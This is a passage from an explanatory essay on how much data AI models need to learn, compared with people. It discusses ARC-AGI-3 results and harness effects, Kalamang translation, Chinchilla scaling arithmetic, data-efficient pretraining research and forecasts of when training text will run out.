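The third version, ARC-AGI-3, comes much closer to the Frostbite comparison. It replaces the static puzzles with short, turn-based games made for the benchmark, each with several levels. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and a list of permitted actions. As Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, the player is not told what the objects are, what the rules are or even what the goal is. The player has to find these out by acting and watching what changes.

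The score depends on how many actions a player uses compared with people who are also new to the game. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula for a completed level:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)², with a maximum of 1

If people need 10 actions, a model that needs 20 scores 25 per cent, and one that needs 50 scores 4 per cent. Later levels carry more weight because they require a better grasp of the rules. Only actions that affect the game count, and thinking time between them is unlimited. A model that scores 30 per cent may therefore have finished more than 30 per cent of the games, but with more actions than people needed.

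Accounts of the human standard differ. In March, The Decoder reported that the standard was the second-best of ten first-time players. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* described it as the median number of actions among people who completed the level, which is easier to match. The tests involved about 500 members of the public, and people solved every game.

When the benchmark was released in March 2026, the highest-scoring of the leading models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent, according to Buntz (2026) in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.78 per cent in early July, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 per cent two weeks later. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent.

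Astra kept notes in a compact shorthand of its own, listing objects, their positions and the effects of each control, and used them to plan sequences of moves. In a separate run in which it could write and execute code, it built small simulations of the games. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find a path, then added one for fighting and another for the guards' movements, and checked their predictions against what happened. Building and testing simulations this way is very close to what Lake and colleagues meant by model-building. ARC Prize points out that the human testers had no code or notepad, so this run isn't a fair comparison with people.

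### Why one model has two scores

ARC Prize published a second score for Astra, 99.9 per cent, on the same day as the score of 62.7 per cent. The two scores come from different *harnesses*, the programs that pass the game to the model and return the model's choices to the game. With the standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long records instead of discarding the oldest parts.

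OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why this matters. With the official harness of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol lost its reasoning after every action and had to work out the game again from a list of past moves and brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, it lost the oldest moves as well. On the 25 public games, the model scored 13.3 per cent with this harness and 38.3 per cent when it kept its reasoning and a summary of the older record. OpenAI had an interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize's results for Astra support the explanation. Astra scored at least 96.7 per cent at every level of reasoning effort with the Provider Adapter, but between 17.5 and 62.7 per cent at the same levels with the standard harness.

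Whether a harness is fair depends on what it adds. In spring, with a harness written by hand for one known game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on that game but 0 on an unfamiliar one. The harness supplied its designers' knowledge of the game. Zeng and colleagues later reported about 99 per cent on the public games with a more general harness, though ARC Prize has not verified this result. Their harness directs the model to write the rules as a program, test the program and plan with it, so the designers supply the method but not the rules. The Provider Adapter supplies neither the method nor the rules. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts settings that a company offers for general use but not those made for the benchmark.

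The standard score is better for comparing different companies' models because the conditions are the same. The higher score seems fairer for comparing a model with a person, because people playing a new game remember what they were thinking a minute ago. A player who forgot this after every move would do badly without being any worse at learning.

On the higher score, Astra needed less experience of the games than people did. It used fewer actions than the human standard on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. Before the release, ARC Prize had expected that even an AI system that solved the games would need many more actions than people to explore them.

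Google and Anthropic have since come close to Astra's result. ARC Prize's November table puts Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72, while OpenAI's newer model, GPT-6.2, reached 100. The table doesn't list the harness, and its figure for GPT-6 comes from the Provider Adapter, so these scores aren't comparable with 62.7 per cent. Many current models still do badly. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55 per cent on ARC-AGI-3.

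### How unfamiliar were the games?

The number of actions a model takes in a game measures only part of its experience. Before playing, each of these models had trained on more text than anyone could read in thousands of lifetimes, including a great deal about games. Some may also have trained on games made to resemble ARC-AGI-3.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the ARC-AGI-3 format had become public. Guanghan Ning then tested the model on Witness, a private collection of interactive puzzle games. Its improvement over its predecessor was much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3, and it was statistically tied with two other models. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.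 Ning thinks these results are consistent with Anthropic having trained the model on this genre of game, but his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

Such training wouldn't make the results worthless, because the official scores come from games that the public can't see, and people who have played many puzzle games also learn the next one faster. But the models' success would then depend on a very large amount of related training as well as a few dozen or a few hundred actions in the new game. Their success also wouldn't show how well they would handle a different type of game.

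Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* reports on a 2026 paper by the computer scientist Julian Togelius and colleagues. They write that when a language model is given a game it has not seen before, "the result is almost certain failure". A program that learns by trial and error, with a reward for curiosity, may need four million keyboard inputs to finish a game, or about 37 hours of play, while people usually manage even entirely new mechanics in under ten hours.

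Togelius and colleagues wrote this before the summer's results on ARC-AGI-3. It no longer holds for the best models as a statement about every unseen game. OpenAI also cites a demonstration by Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI, in which GPT-5.6 Sol won a randomised daily challenge in the commercial game *Slay the Spire 2*. The game came out after the model's training data ended, but it is a sequel to a popular one, and this is a single demonstration.

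Togelius and colleagues propose a much harder test. An AI system would have to play and win the 100 most popular games on Steam or Apple's App Store, without training on any of them, in about the time people need. No system has done anything like this. Commercial games may require fast reactions, last for dozens of hours and have no single goal. In ARC-AGI-3's games, the player has unlimited time for each move, the same action always has the same effect in the same situation, and every level has a definite end. ARC Prize acknowledges these limits and does not claim that Astra has general intelligence.

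Familiarity with a game doesn't guarantee that a model will play it well either. *Playing With AI* (2026) tested leading models of early 2026 on *Zork*, a text adventure from 1977. The models completed about 10 per cent of the game on average, and the best, Claude Opus 4.5, completed about 20 per cent. Complete solutions to *Zork* have circulated online for decades, so the models had probably trained on some of them. Their failure seems to come more from trouble keeping track of places and plans over a long game than from a lack of examples. All of these models are older than those that did well on ARC-AGI-3.

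### A language from one book

Marcus complained that deep learning had no way to learn from an explanation, such as a definition. Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers in the Indonesian part of New Guinea, made it possible to test this on a large scale. Hardly any Kalamang exists online, so a language model cannot have learned much of it in pretraining, but a linguist has written a grammar of about 500 pages.

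In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (2023), Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues gave language models material from this grammar, a bilingual word list and about 400 translated sentences, then had them translate new sentences. The researchers scored the translations from 0 to 100, based on how many short sequences of letters matched the correct translation. The best model scored 44.7 from Kalamang into English and 45.8 in the other direction. One of the researchers, who had learned Kalamang from the same materials, scored 51.6 and 57.0. In 2024 Google reported that its Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take in the whole book at once, translated into Kalamang about as well as he did.

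When models translated Kalamang with the help of a grammar book, nearly all of the improvement came from the book's example sentences, not its explanations. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) found this in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* by separating the hundreds of translated examples from the explanatory text and giving the models each part on its own. They found similar results for Nepali and Guarani. They also fine-tuned a small conventional translation network on the Kalamang examples, and it did about as well as a language model with the book.

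A short summary of the language's grammatical features did help the models judge whether sentences were grammatical and label the parts of words. But for translation, the models learned mainly from examples, as Marcus had described. They had only hundreds of sentence pairs and a word list, whereas conventional translation systems usually train on millions of pairs. Vast pretraining had already given them English and a general familiarity with how languages work. The human translator had both the examples and the explanations, so his scores don't show how much a person gains from being told the rules. Neither paper covers the models of 2026.

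### A single number

All of these tests except Omniglot offer at least two examples or a chance to experiment. In *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bazigaran and Sohn (2025) looked at what a language model does with only one example.

In the *number game*, the player sees one or more numbers that belong to an unknown concept and judges which other numbers from 1 to 100 also belong to it. Given only 15, people tend to accept nearby numbers and multiples of 5. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, mostly accepted only 15. Given 15 and 70, it found a rule that fitted both, as people did.

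To explain this, Bazigaran and Sohn compared the answers with those of a Bayesian learner, which considers rules, such as "multiples of 5", and intervals, such as "20 to 30". It treats the examples as random members of the concept, so each example of a concept with *n* members has a probability of 1/*n*. The example 15 has a probability of 1/20 under "multiples of 5", because there are 20 multiples of 5 up to 100, but a probability of 1 under "only 15". A learner that always chose the concept giving the example the highest probability would therefore never generalize beyond that example.

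With 15 and 70, "only 15" no longer fits. The smallest interval that contains both has 56 members and gives the pair a probability of 1/56², or 1 in 3,136. "Multiples of 5" gives it 1/20², or 1 in 400, so it fits better. The full Bayesian learner also uses a prior, and it averages over all concepts, weighted by their probability, instead of choosing one, so it can generalise even from a single 15. People's answers were closest to those of learners that use a prior and average over concepts, while o1-mini's were closest to those of the learner that only picks the best-fitting concept.

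With four examples, o1-mini matched the full Bayesian learner about as closely as people did. It had clearly learned the number concepts in training, but it needed more examples than people did to apply them. GPT-4o and two other models generalised less well than o1-mini.

This is the only newer result in which a network needed more examples than people for something so simple, but it is weak evidence about current models. The prompt gave minimal instructions and asked for direct yes-or-no answers, and a model may take a lone example more literally than a person would. Bazigaran and Sohn call for tests of newer models. The high scores on ARC-AGI-1 and 2 can't replace those tests, because the puzzles nearly always provide a second pair of grids to rule out the wrong idea.

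## How much data does training need today?

The weights of the language models that solved ARC puzzles and unfamiliar games stayed the same while they worked. The models kept what they learned only in the prompt or in their notes. To keep a new skill permanently, a model still needs training, and Patel doubts that training has become much more efficient. In his June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he argues that models have improved mainly because companies added more and better data and used more computation to produce it.

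### Better data or better learning?

Much of the new data comes from *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts problems and an automatic checker or a grader scores its answers. In a common version, the model attempts each problem many times, and training makes the attempts that scored above the average for that problem more likely and the others less likely. Patel regards this as a way to manufacture data, because it turns computation into correct solutions for the model to imitate.

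The method works only if some attempts succeed. A model that solves a problem once in 20 attempts will produce about five correct solutions in 100 and can learn from those. If it succeeds only once in a thousand, there is a 90 per cent chance that all 100 attempts fail. They then all get the same score, and the model learns nothing. According to Patel, this is why companies also need vast numbers of solutions written by experts. He points to job advertisements for people who turn old documents into polished Word files, write realistic securities filings or draw up template market research.

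Patel also points out that models with public weights lag only about four months behind the best private ones. He reasons that a rival can collect data by querying a leading model but can't copy the details of how that model was trained, so data must matter most. This is suggestive at best, because researchers also publish methods and change employers, and a model that has caught up on benchmarks may still be behind in ways the benchmarks don't measure.

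Patel doesn't think the companies are wasting their money. A person who had to read every public program on the internet to become a competent programmer would be unemployable, but a model has to learn a skill only once and can then use it in billions of sessions.

In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, who worked with Hinton on the ImageNet network of 2012 and later co-founded OpenAI, told Patel in *Ilya Sutskever* that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and that this was the most fundamental problem. He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks current models are like a more extreme version of the first.

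Sutskever also doubted that evolution explains the difference. People may have inherited a lot of help with seeing and moving, since their ancestors needed those skills for hundreds of millions of years. But mathematics and programming are recent, and people still learn them quickly and reliably. He took this as a sign that people have a better way of learning. That doesn't necessarily follow, because people may learn programming with abilities that evolved for language and planning. Sutskever also offered no measurements, and his company, Safe Superintelligence, has a stake in new methods. But he wasn't a long-standing opponent of large networks and large data sets, having helped to make the case for them.

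### Could larger models close the gap?

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that larger models need less text to reach the same error. The human brain has about 100 trillion connections, while Patel estimates that the most advanced models have roughly 5 trillion weights. One might therefore hope that models will learn as efficiently as people once they are large enough.

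A *scaling law* lets us estimate how much this could help. It is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that gives a model's error from its size and its amount of training data. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), who trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the paper that introduced Chinchilla:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

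Here *L* is the error in predicting the next token, *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the error that would remain with an infinite model and infinite data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra error from the model's limited size, and the third is that from limited data. The fitted values are *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

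Suppose a developer has a fixed amount of computation, which is approximately 6*ND* operations. Making the model 1 per cent larger then means training it on 1 per cent less text. This lowers the size term by α per cent of its value and raises the data term by β per cent of its value. When the developer has found the best division, the two changes cancel out:

α × *A*/*N*^α = β × *B*/*D*^β

The size term is therefore β/α, or 0.82, times the data term. An infinitely large model would have no size term, so its data term could be 1.82 times as large without raising the total error. Since the data term depends on *D*^0.28, the model could manage with less data by a factor of

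(1 + β/α)^(1/β) = 1.82^3.57 ≈ 8.5

For example, the best use of about 6 × 10^23 operations, according to the formula, is to train a model of 32 billion weights on 3 trillion tokens. The model's error is 1.69 + 0.11 + 0.13 = 1.93. An infinitely large model would reach the same error with about 350 billion tokens.

Patel uses the same argument and rounds the result to ten. The exact constants make little difference. Researchers at Epoch AI refitted the formula to the Chinchilla data in 2024 and got exponents of about 0.35 and 0.37, which give a factor of about 7. If models train on at least 50,000 times as many words as a typical person encounters, no increase in size comes close to closing that gap. Patel concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve.

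The calculation assumes that the developer divided computation between model size and data in the best way for training, which companies rarely do. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) explains that they often train a small model on far more text than the formula recommends, because a small model is cheaper to run. For a model of 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens, the size term is about twice the data term, and an infinitely large model would need only about a fifty-fifth of the data to match it. So companies use part of the text in current training runs to save money later, when they run the model. But a factor of 55 is still far smaller than 50,000.

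Patel's ratio also compares learners that end up with different abilities. A model trained on trillions of tokens knows far more facts, languages and programming tools than any 18-year-old. Nobody knows how much text it would take to train a model that knows only what a typical 18-year-old knows, or whether today's methods could produce one. The ratio of 50,000 is therefore a poor measure of the difference in efficiency, although models trained on about as many words as a child encounters show that the difference is real.

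### Getting more out of the same text

The Chinchilla formula describes training on fresh text in a single pass. When computation is plentiful and text is scarce, developers have other options, such as repeating the text. According to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to four passes over the same text worked almost as well as new text, but the benefit of further passes fell quickly.

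In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how well a model can do with unlimited computation but only 200 million tokens, about as many words as a typical person hears and reads by adulthood. Repeating the text and enlarging the network helped at first, but then made the results worse because the networks began to memorise the text. A network with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million.

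Kim and colleagues fixed this with weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero and had led the modular-addition network to a general method. Their largest networks needed about 30 times the usual strength. Larger networks then did better again, but the gains soon became small. From a fitted curve, they estimated that the error would fall only from about 3.47 with 1.4 billion weights to 3.43 with an infinitely large network.

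Training several networks separately and combining their predictions helped more. Kim and colleagues estimated that infinitely many, infinitely large networks would reach an error of 3.17, compared with 3.75 for the best network trained in the standard way. This would raise the typical probability given to the right next token from 2.4 to 4.2 per cent. Standard training would need 5.17 times as much text to do as well. The largest group they trained, five networks of 1.4 billion weights each, matched standard training on 3.75 times as much text. Users wouldn't have to run all the networks, because a single network trained partly on text generated by a group of eight kept 83 per cent of the group's advantage.

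Kim and colleagues also continued training one of Meta's small Llama models on mathematical text. Eight copies trained on 4 billion tokens and used together averaged 40.6 per cent on three mathematics tests, while a single copy trained in the default way on all 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2 per cent. They count this as a 17.5-fold saving in data. Part of the saving came from poor default settings, since better settings and repeated text alone raised the score of a single copy trained on the 4 billion tokens from 30.6 to 35.8 per cent.

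The largest data saving in pretraining from scratch comes from Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), a contest in which everyone trains on the same 100 million tokens with no limit on computation. In March 2026, Q Labs reported that a group of networks with 18 billion weights in total, or 180 for every token, did as well as a standard model trained on a billion tokens. Much of this tenfold saving already comes from using more weights, so we can't multiply it by the factor of 8.5 from the scaling law.

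Another weakness of the Chinchilla formula is that it treats network size and data separately, which implies that extra text lowers the error by the same amount for a small network as for a large one. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained networks of five sizes on 100 to 400 million tokens, repeated many times, and found that larger networks gained more from extra text. A formula that links size and data predicted their results much better. The factor of 8.5 is therefore only a rough guide to what a very large network could do with repeated text.

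Xu and colleagues also hid random tokens in a second copy of each passage, which makes it harder for a network to rely on memorised details. They estimate that this helped about as much as training on 1.3 times as much text. Their largest network, trained on 100 million tokens, improved from 45 to 55 per cent on a set of yes-or-no questions, which is only slightly better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

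Another way to get more out of a small collection of text is to have a model rewrite it. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, had a language model rephrase each of 164,000 web documents up to 32 times, then trained a small network on the originals and the new versions. The network did as well as if it had been trained on 1.48 times as much original text. Splitting each document into pieces and inserting explanations of how one piece leads to the next raised that figure to 1.80.

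But the model that did the rewriting, Llama 3.1 8B, had trained on trillions of tokens. If we count that training, the small network drew on far more text than its own 200 million tokens. The researchers expect that a model trained only on the original collection could eventually do the rewriting, which would reduce the total data needed, but they lacked the resources to test this.

Researchers have reported smaller savings for models that train on tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. The last two columns show how many tokens the standard model and the improved one needed for the same result:

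| Change to training | Weights | Standard | Improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra links between neighbouring tokens | 8 billion | 1 trillion | about 700 billion |
| Twice the computation for each token | 700 million | 400 billion | 233 billion |
| A short first phase on artificial data | 3 billion | 84 billion | 63 billion |

These results come, in that order, from *Physics of Language Models* (2026), *Mixture-of-Loops Transformer* (2026) and *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026). *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) reports that a fourth design, which reuses computation from the previous token, cuts the required text by 27 per cent.

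Even savings of this size may not last. *Physics of Language Models* warns that many methods appear to save 30 per cent or more until someone tunes the standard model they are compared with. It cites one family of methods whose advantage shrank to at most 9 per cent for a model with 1.2 billion weights. The artificial first phase also helped a 7-billion-weight model only about half as much as a 3-billion-weight one, though the larger model had trained on less text for its size.

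Training has therefore become more data-efficient, but mostly where researchers use far more computation on a small amount of text. Nobody has shown that the tenfold saving carries over to the largest models. If it did, a ratio of 50,000 to 1 would still be 5,000 to 1.

### How often a fact must appear

Averages over a whole text collection don't show how much data a model needs to learn one particular thing. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues examined this for facts by counting, for each question in a trivia test, the pretraining documents that mentioned both the subject of the question and the answer. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, got about 25 per cent of the questions right when there were around ten such documents and more than 55 per cent when there were around 10,000.

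Well-known facts could also be easier for some other reason. To test this, the researchers removed documents about certain facts from a collection and trained a smaller model on the rest. It did worse on questions about those facts. Larger models learned more of the rare facts, but the researchers estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on them. Giving the model a relevant document in the prompt helped much more.

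It is hard to control how often a fact appears in real text and in what words. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li avoided this problem by training networks on biographies of invented people. In *Knowledge Capacity Scaling Laws* (2024), they found that networks stored about two bits of knowledge per weight if each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, but only about one bit if it appeared 100 times. These figures apply to networks filled to capacity, and a network with room to spare can learn a single fact from fewer appearances.

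Variety mattered at least as much as repetition. In an earlier experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a network on one biography per person, repeated many times, and taught it to answer questions about half of the people. It correctly answered fewer than one in ten questions about the other half, even though it could reproduce their biographies. When each person had five biographies with different wording and sentence order, it answered more than nine in ten correctly. Variety also helped far more than repetition in Lake and Baroni's experiment with "daxy".

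A person can answer a question about someone's birthplace after reading one biography. People also forget most of what they read once, so their advantage over the network on trivia is smaller than it looks. But someone who can recite a biography can nearly always answer questions about it, and the network could not do this until it had seen the same facts in several forms.

### In the weights or in the prompt

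The network's trouble with a fact may come from how training stores it. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned models on sentences that named an invented person and then described him, for example as the composer of a particular piece of music. The models learned to give the description when prompted with the name, but when asked who had composed the piece, they did no better than if they had never seen the sentence.

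A model has no such trouble if the sentence is in its prompt. In *On the Generalization of Language Models from In-Context Learning and Finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave a version of Google's Gemini the same information either as fine-tuning data or in the prompt. Many of the statements used invented words, so the model could not have learned them in pretraining. In some tests the model had to reverse a statement, for example by inferring from "femp are more dangerous than glon" that glon are less dangerous than femp. In others it had to combine two statements to reach a conclusion.

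Overall, the model drew such conclusions more flexibly from the prompt than from fine-tuning. When the sentences from *The Reversal Curse* were in the prompt, it answered the reversed questions almost perfectly, but after fine-tuning on them it hardly ever answered correctly. However, fine-tuning could also teach reversals if the facts belonged to a larger body of connected knowledge.

This matters for the critics' argument because both conditions use the same pretrained model and the same sentences. The model could reverse a comparison given in the prompt, so its failure after fine-tuning was probably due to the way training changes the weights rather than a missing concept. The result also suggests one reason pretraining takes so much text. If training stores a fact mainly in the form in which it appeared, the text has to contain the fact in every form that a user might need.

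Lampinen and colleagues found a partial remedy. They had the model draw conclusions from the sentences in its prompt, then added those conclusions to the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned model did much better on the tests, and on some it did better than the model that had the sentences in its prompt. Without new facts from outside, the model used computation to turn a few sentences into many, as a student might work out what a chapter implies instead of rereading it.

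### A thousand examples, or one

Some skills take very few additional examples, even when training changes the weights. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected about 59,000 difficult questions, mainly in mathematics and science, and selected 1,000 for quality, difficulty and variety. Each came with a long solution written by one of Google's reasoning models. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model with 32 billion weights, on these examples took 26 minutes.

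The original model solved 8 of the 30 problems in a demanding American mathematics competition. After fine-tuning on 1,000 selected examples, it solved 15, or 17 when the researchers made it continue reasoning past the point where it would have stopped. Fine-tuning on all 59,000 examples raised the score only to 16, while fine-tuning on 1,000 chosen at random gave 11, so the choice of examples mattered more than their number.

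In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), Yiping Wang and colleagues trained a small mathematical model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on a single problem. The model's accuracy on a standard set of 500 problems rose from 36.0 to 73.6 per cent, as high as after training on about 1,200 problems. It also improved on types of mathematics unrelated to the type it was trained on.

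This training used only one example, but the model attempted it roughly a million times, with about a thousand attempts in each of more than a thousand training steps. The model had also trained on an enormous amount of mathematical text beforehand. By the researchers' own estimate, correcting the format of answers accounted for all but 8.6 points of the 37.6-point improvement.

A single problem can't contain the knowledge needed to solve hundreds of others, so most of that knowledge must have been in the model already. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found even stronger evidence of this in *Spurious Rewards*. They rewarded a larger model from the same family at random, whether or not its answers were right. Its score on the same 500 problems rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers. The random rewards contained no information about mathematics. They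 seem to have strengthened methods the model already tended to use, such as writing out its reasoning as computer code. Models from other families, which didn't tend to use these methods, often gained little or nothing.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained by reinforcement learning did better than the original models with one attempt at each problem, but the original models solved more problems when each had hundreds of attempts. Reinforcement learning had made good solutions more likely, but had apparently added few that the original models couldn't already produce. This fits Patel's point that the method needs some successful attempts to start from. The result doesn't show that much longer training on more varied problems would have the same limit.

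Drawing out an ability is still a kind of learning, because the weights change and the improvement lasts and carries over to new problems. Someone who wants a model to do mathematics has little reason to care where the ability came from. But drawing out an ability is weak evidence of how many examples a model needs to acquire knowledge or a skill that it lacks. The invented biographies are better evidence, because a network could not have learned an invented person's birthplace from its earlier training. In that case, a single wording was not enough, however often the network saw it.

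## Did the expected ceiling arrive?

An inefficient learner can keep improving as long as someone supplies the data. Between 2017 and 2024, several people predicted that deep learning was close to a limit, but they did not all mean the same limit. Chollet wrote about image and speech recognition, Marcus about deep learning used without other methods, and Ilya Sutskever and the research organisation Epoch AI about text from the web.

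### Vision and speech

In December 2017, Chollet remarked that work on problems such as vision and speech had entered "diminishing returns territory". He was describing the previous two years, so the remark was more an observation than a forecast. Marcus opened his paper with it a month later.

Chollet was probably right about the tests of the time. Halving an error rate from 20 to 10 per cent removes ten mistakes in every hundred pictures, while halving it from 2 to 1 per cent removes only one. But his remark did not cover problems where deep learning had not yet made a breakthrough. The largest gains of the following years came in writing, programming and mathematics, from models first trained on unlabelled text.

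Low error rates on the old tests also didn't mean that machines could see as well as people. According to BestHub's *2026 AI Index*, a summary of Stanford University's yearly report, the best models read a clock face correctly only 50.1 per cent of the time.

### A wall without a date

In January 2018, Marcus wrote that deep learning might be approaching a wall and that he had expected this since 2012. He did not say when progress would stop or on which test.

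He returned to the subject in March 2022 in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, an essay for the magazine Nautilus. The text is more cautious than the title. He wrote that "we may already be running into scaling limits" and are "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns".

Marcus had several reasons. Scaling laws describe how well a model predicts words, which he did not accept as a measure of comprehension. They are also only observed regularities, so they might stop holding. Research on models larger than GPT-3 had found that greater size was starting to help less with truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. In a 2021 competition at NetHack, a game that creates a new dungeon each time, a program built on explicit rules beat the best deep learning entries by three to one.

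Marcus also recalled a failed prediction by Hinton, a proponent of deep learning. In 2016 Hinton had said that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would obviously do better within five years. Marcus wrote that six years later it had not replaced a single radiologist.

Test scores have risen a great deal since that essay. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best model scored 125.8 in March 2023 (OpenAI's GPT-4), 142.3 in December 2024 (o1) and 167 in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra). A point on this scale has no fixed meaning, and companies may train their models for the tests behind it. The index is good evidence that progress on such tests did not stop, but it can't show how far the models are from general intelligence.

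The rise was steeper on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems. The best model solved about 5 per cent of them in July 2025. The technology site QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent by September 2026. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath in between and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. The audit behind those corrections covered all of FrontierMath, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

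But faulty problems can't explain most of the rise. Even if 42 per cent of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a perfect mathematician would have scored 58 per cent, not 5. A more serious limitation is that these problems have definite answers that a program can check, and current training methods work especially well on such problems.

Returns did diminish in one sense. In the Chinchilla formula, each halving of the part of the error that comes from limited data takes about 12 times as much text. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, estimates that the computation used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold every year since 2010. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at close to $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in 2023.

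So a fairly steady rise in scores has required an exponential rise in resources. If Marcus meant only this by diminishing returns, he was right. But rising costs don't stop progress while companies can and will pay them, and he was wrong if he meant that systems built on deep learning would soon stop improving.

### How long would the text last?

Epoch AI's forecasts are easier to check because they give amounts and dates. In November 2022, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues predicted in *Will we run out of ML data?* that developers would exhaust high-quality text before 2026, most likely in 2024, and that other text would last until some time between 2030 and 2050. They admitted that their assumption of no major innovations in data efficiency was unrealistic. A poll of several team members gave only about a 20 per cent chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of models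 by 2040.

The team correctly predicted how fast developers would use text but underestimated how much usable text existed. It had estimated the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens. By 2024 the largest training sets were about that size, but no shortage followed. Other researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages could produce better models than hand-picked books and papers, and the web has far more text. They had also found that a model can train on the same text several times with little loss.

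Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) took both findings into account when they revised the forecast in *Will we run out of data?* They estimated that Google's index covers about 250 billion web pages, with an average of 7,000 bytes of text each. At 4 bytes per token, that makes about 440 trillion tokens, or 510 trillion after they allowed for the uncertainty in each figure. They considered 10 to 40 per cent of web text good enough for training and assumed that repeating it could be equivalent to having up to five times as much data. They estimated the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. For example, a fifth of 510 trillion tokens, used three times, is equivalent to about 300 trillion.

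The largest training sets had been growing by a factor of 2.4 a year. To get from 10 trillion tokens to 300 trillion, they would have to grow thirtyfold, which takes

log(30) / log(2.4) ≈ 3.9 years

This leads to 2028, the middle of the forecast, which has an 80 per cent range from 2026 to 2032.

A stock of text twice as large would last only about ten months longer at this rate of growth. New text doesn't help much either, since the amount of data on the internet grows by only about 7 per cent a year, as Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, said in Semafor's *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?*. Companies may also lose access to some of the existing text. Jones (2024), in *The AI revolution is running out of data. What can researchers do?*, reports a sharp increase in the number of websites that block the programs AI companies use to collect text.

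The 2024 forecast has not failed, because late 2026 is only the start of its range. But outsiders can't easily check it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which still cites the forecast, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of the training sets for several of their largest models.

Villalobos and colleagues expected progress to continue after the text ran out. Developers could still make models larger without adding text. By the Chinchilla formula, an infinitely large model trained on the whole stock would do as well as a balanced model trained on 8.5 times as much text. That balanced model would also need nearly 6 times as many weights as one matched to the stock, and therefore about 50 times the computation. At the recent growth rate, computation increases fiftyfold in two to three years, so larger models could make up for at most two to three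 years of missing growth in text. Epoch AI's own estimate is the equivalent of up to a hundredfold increase in computation, followed by a plateau unless someone finds new methods, which the researchers expected to happen.

### "But one internet"

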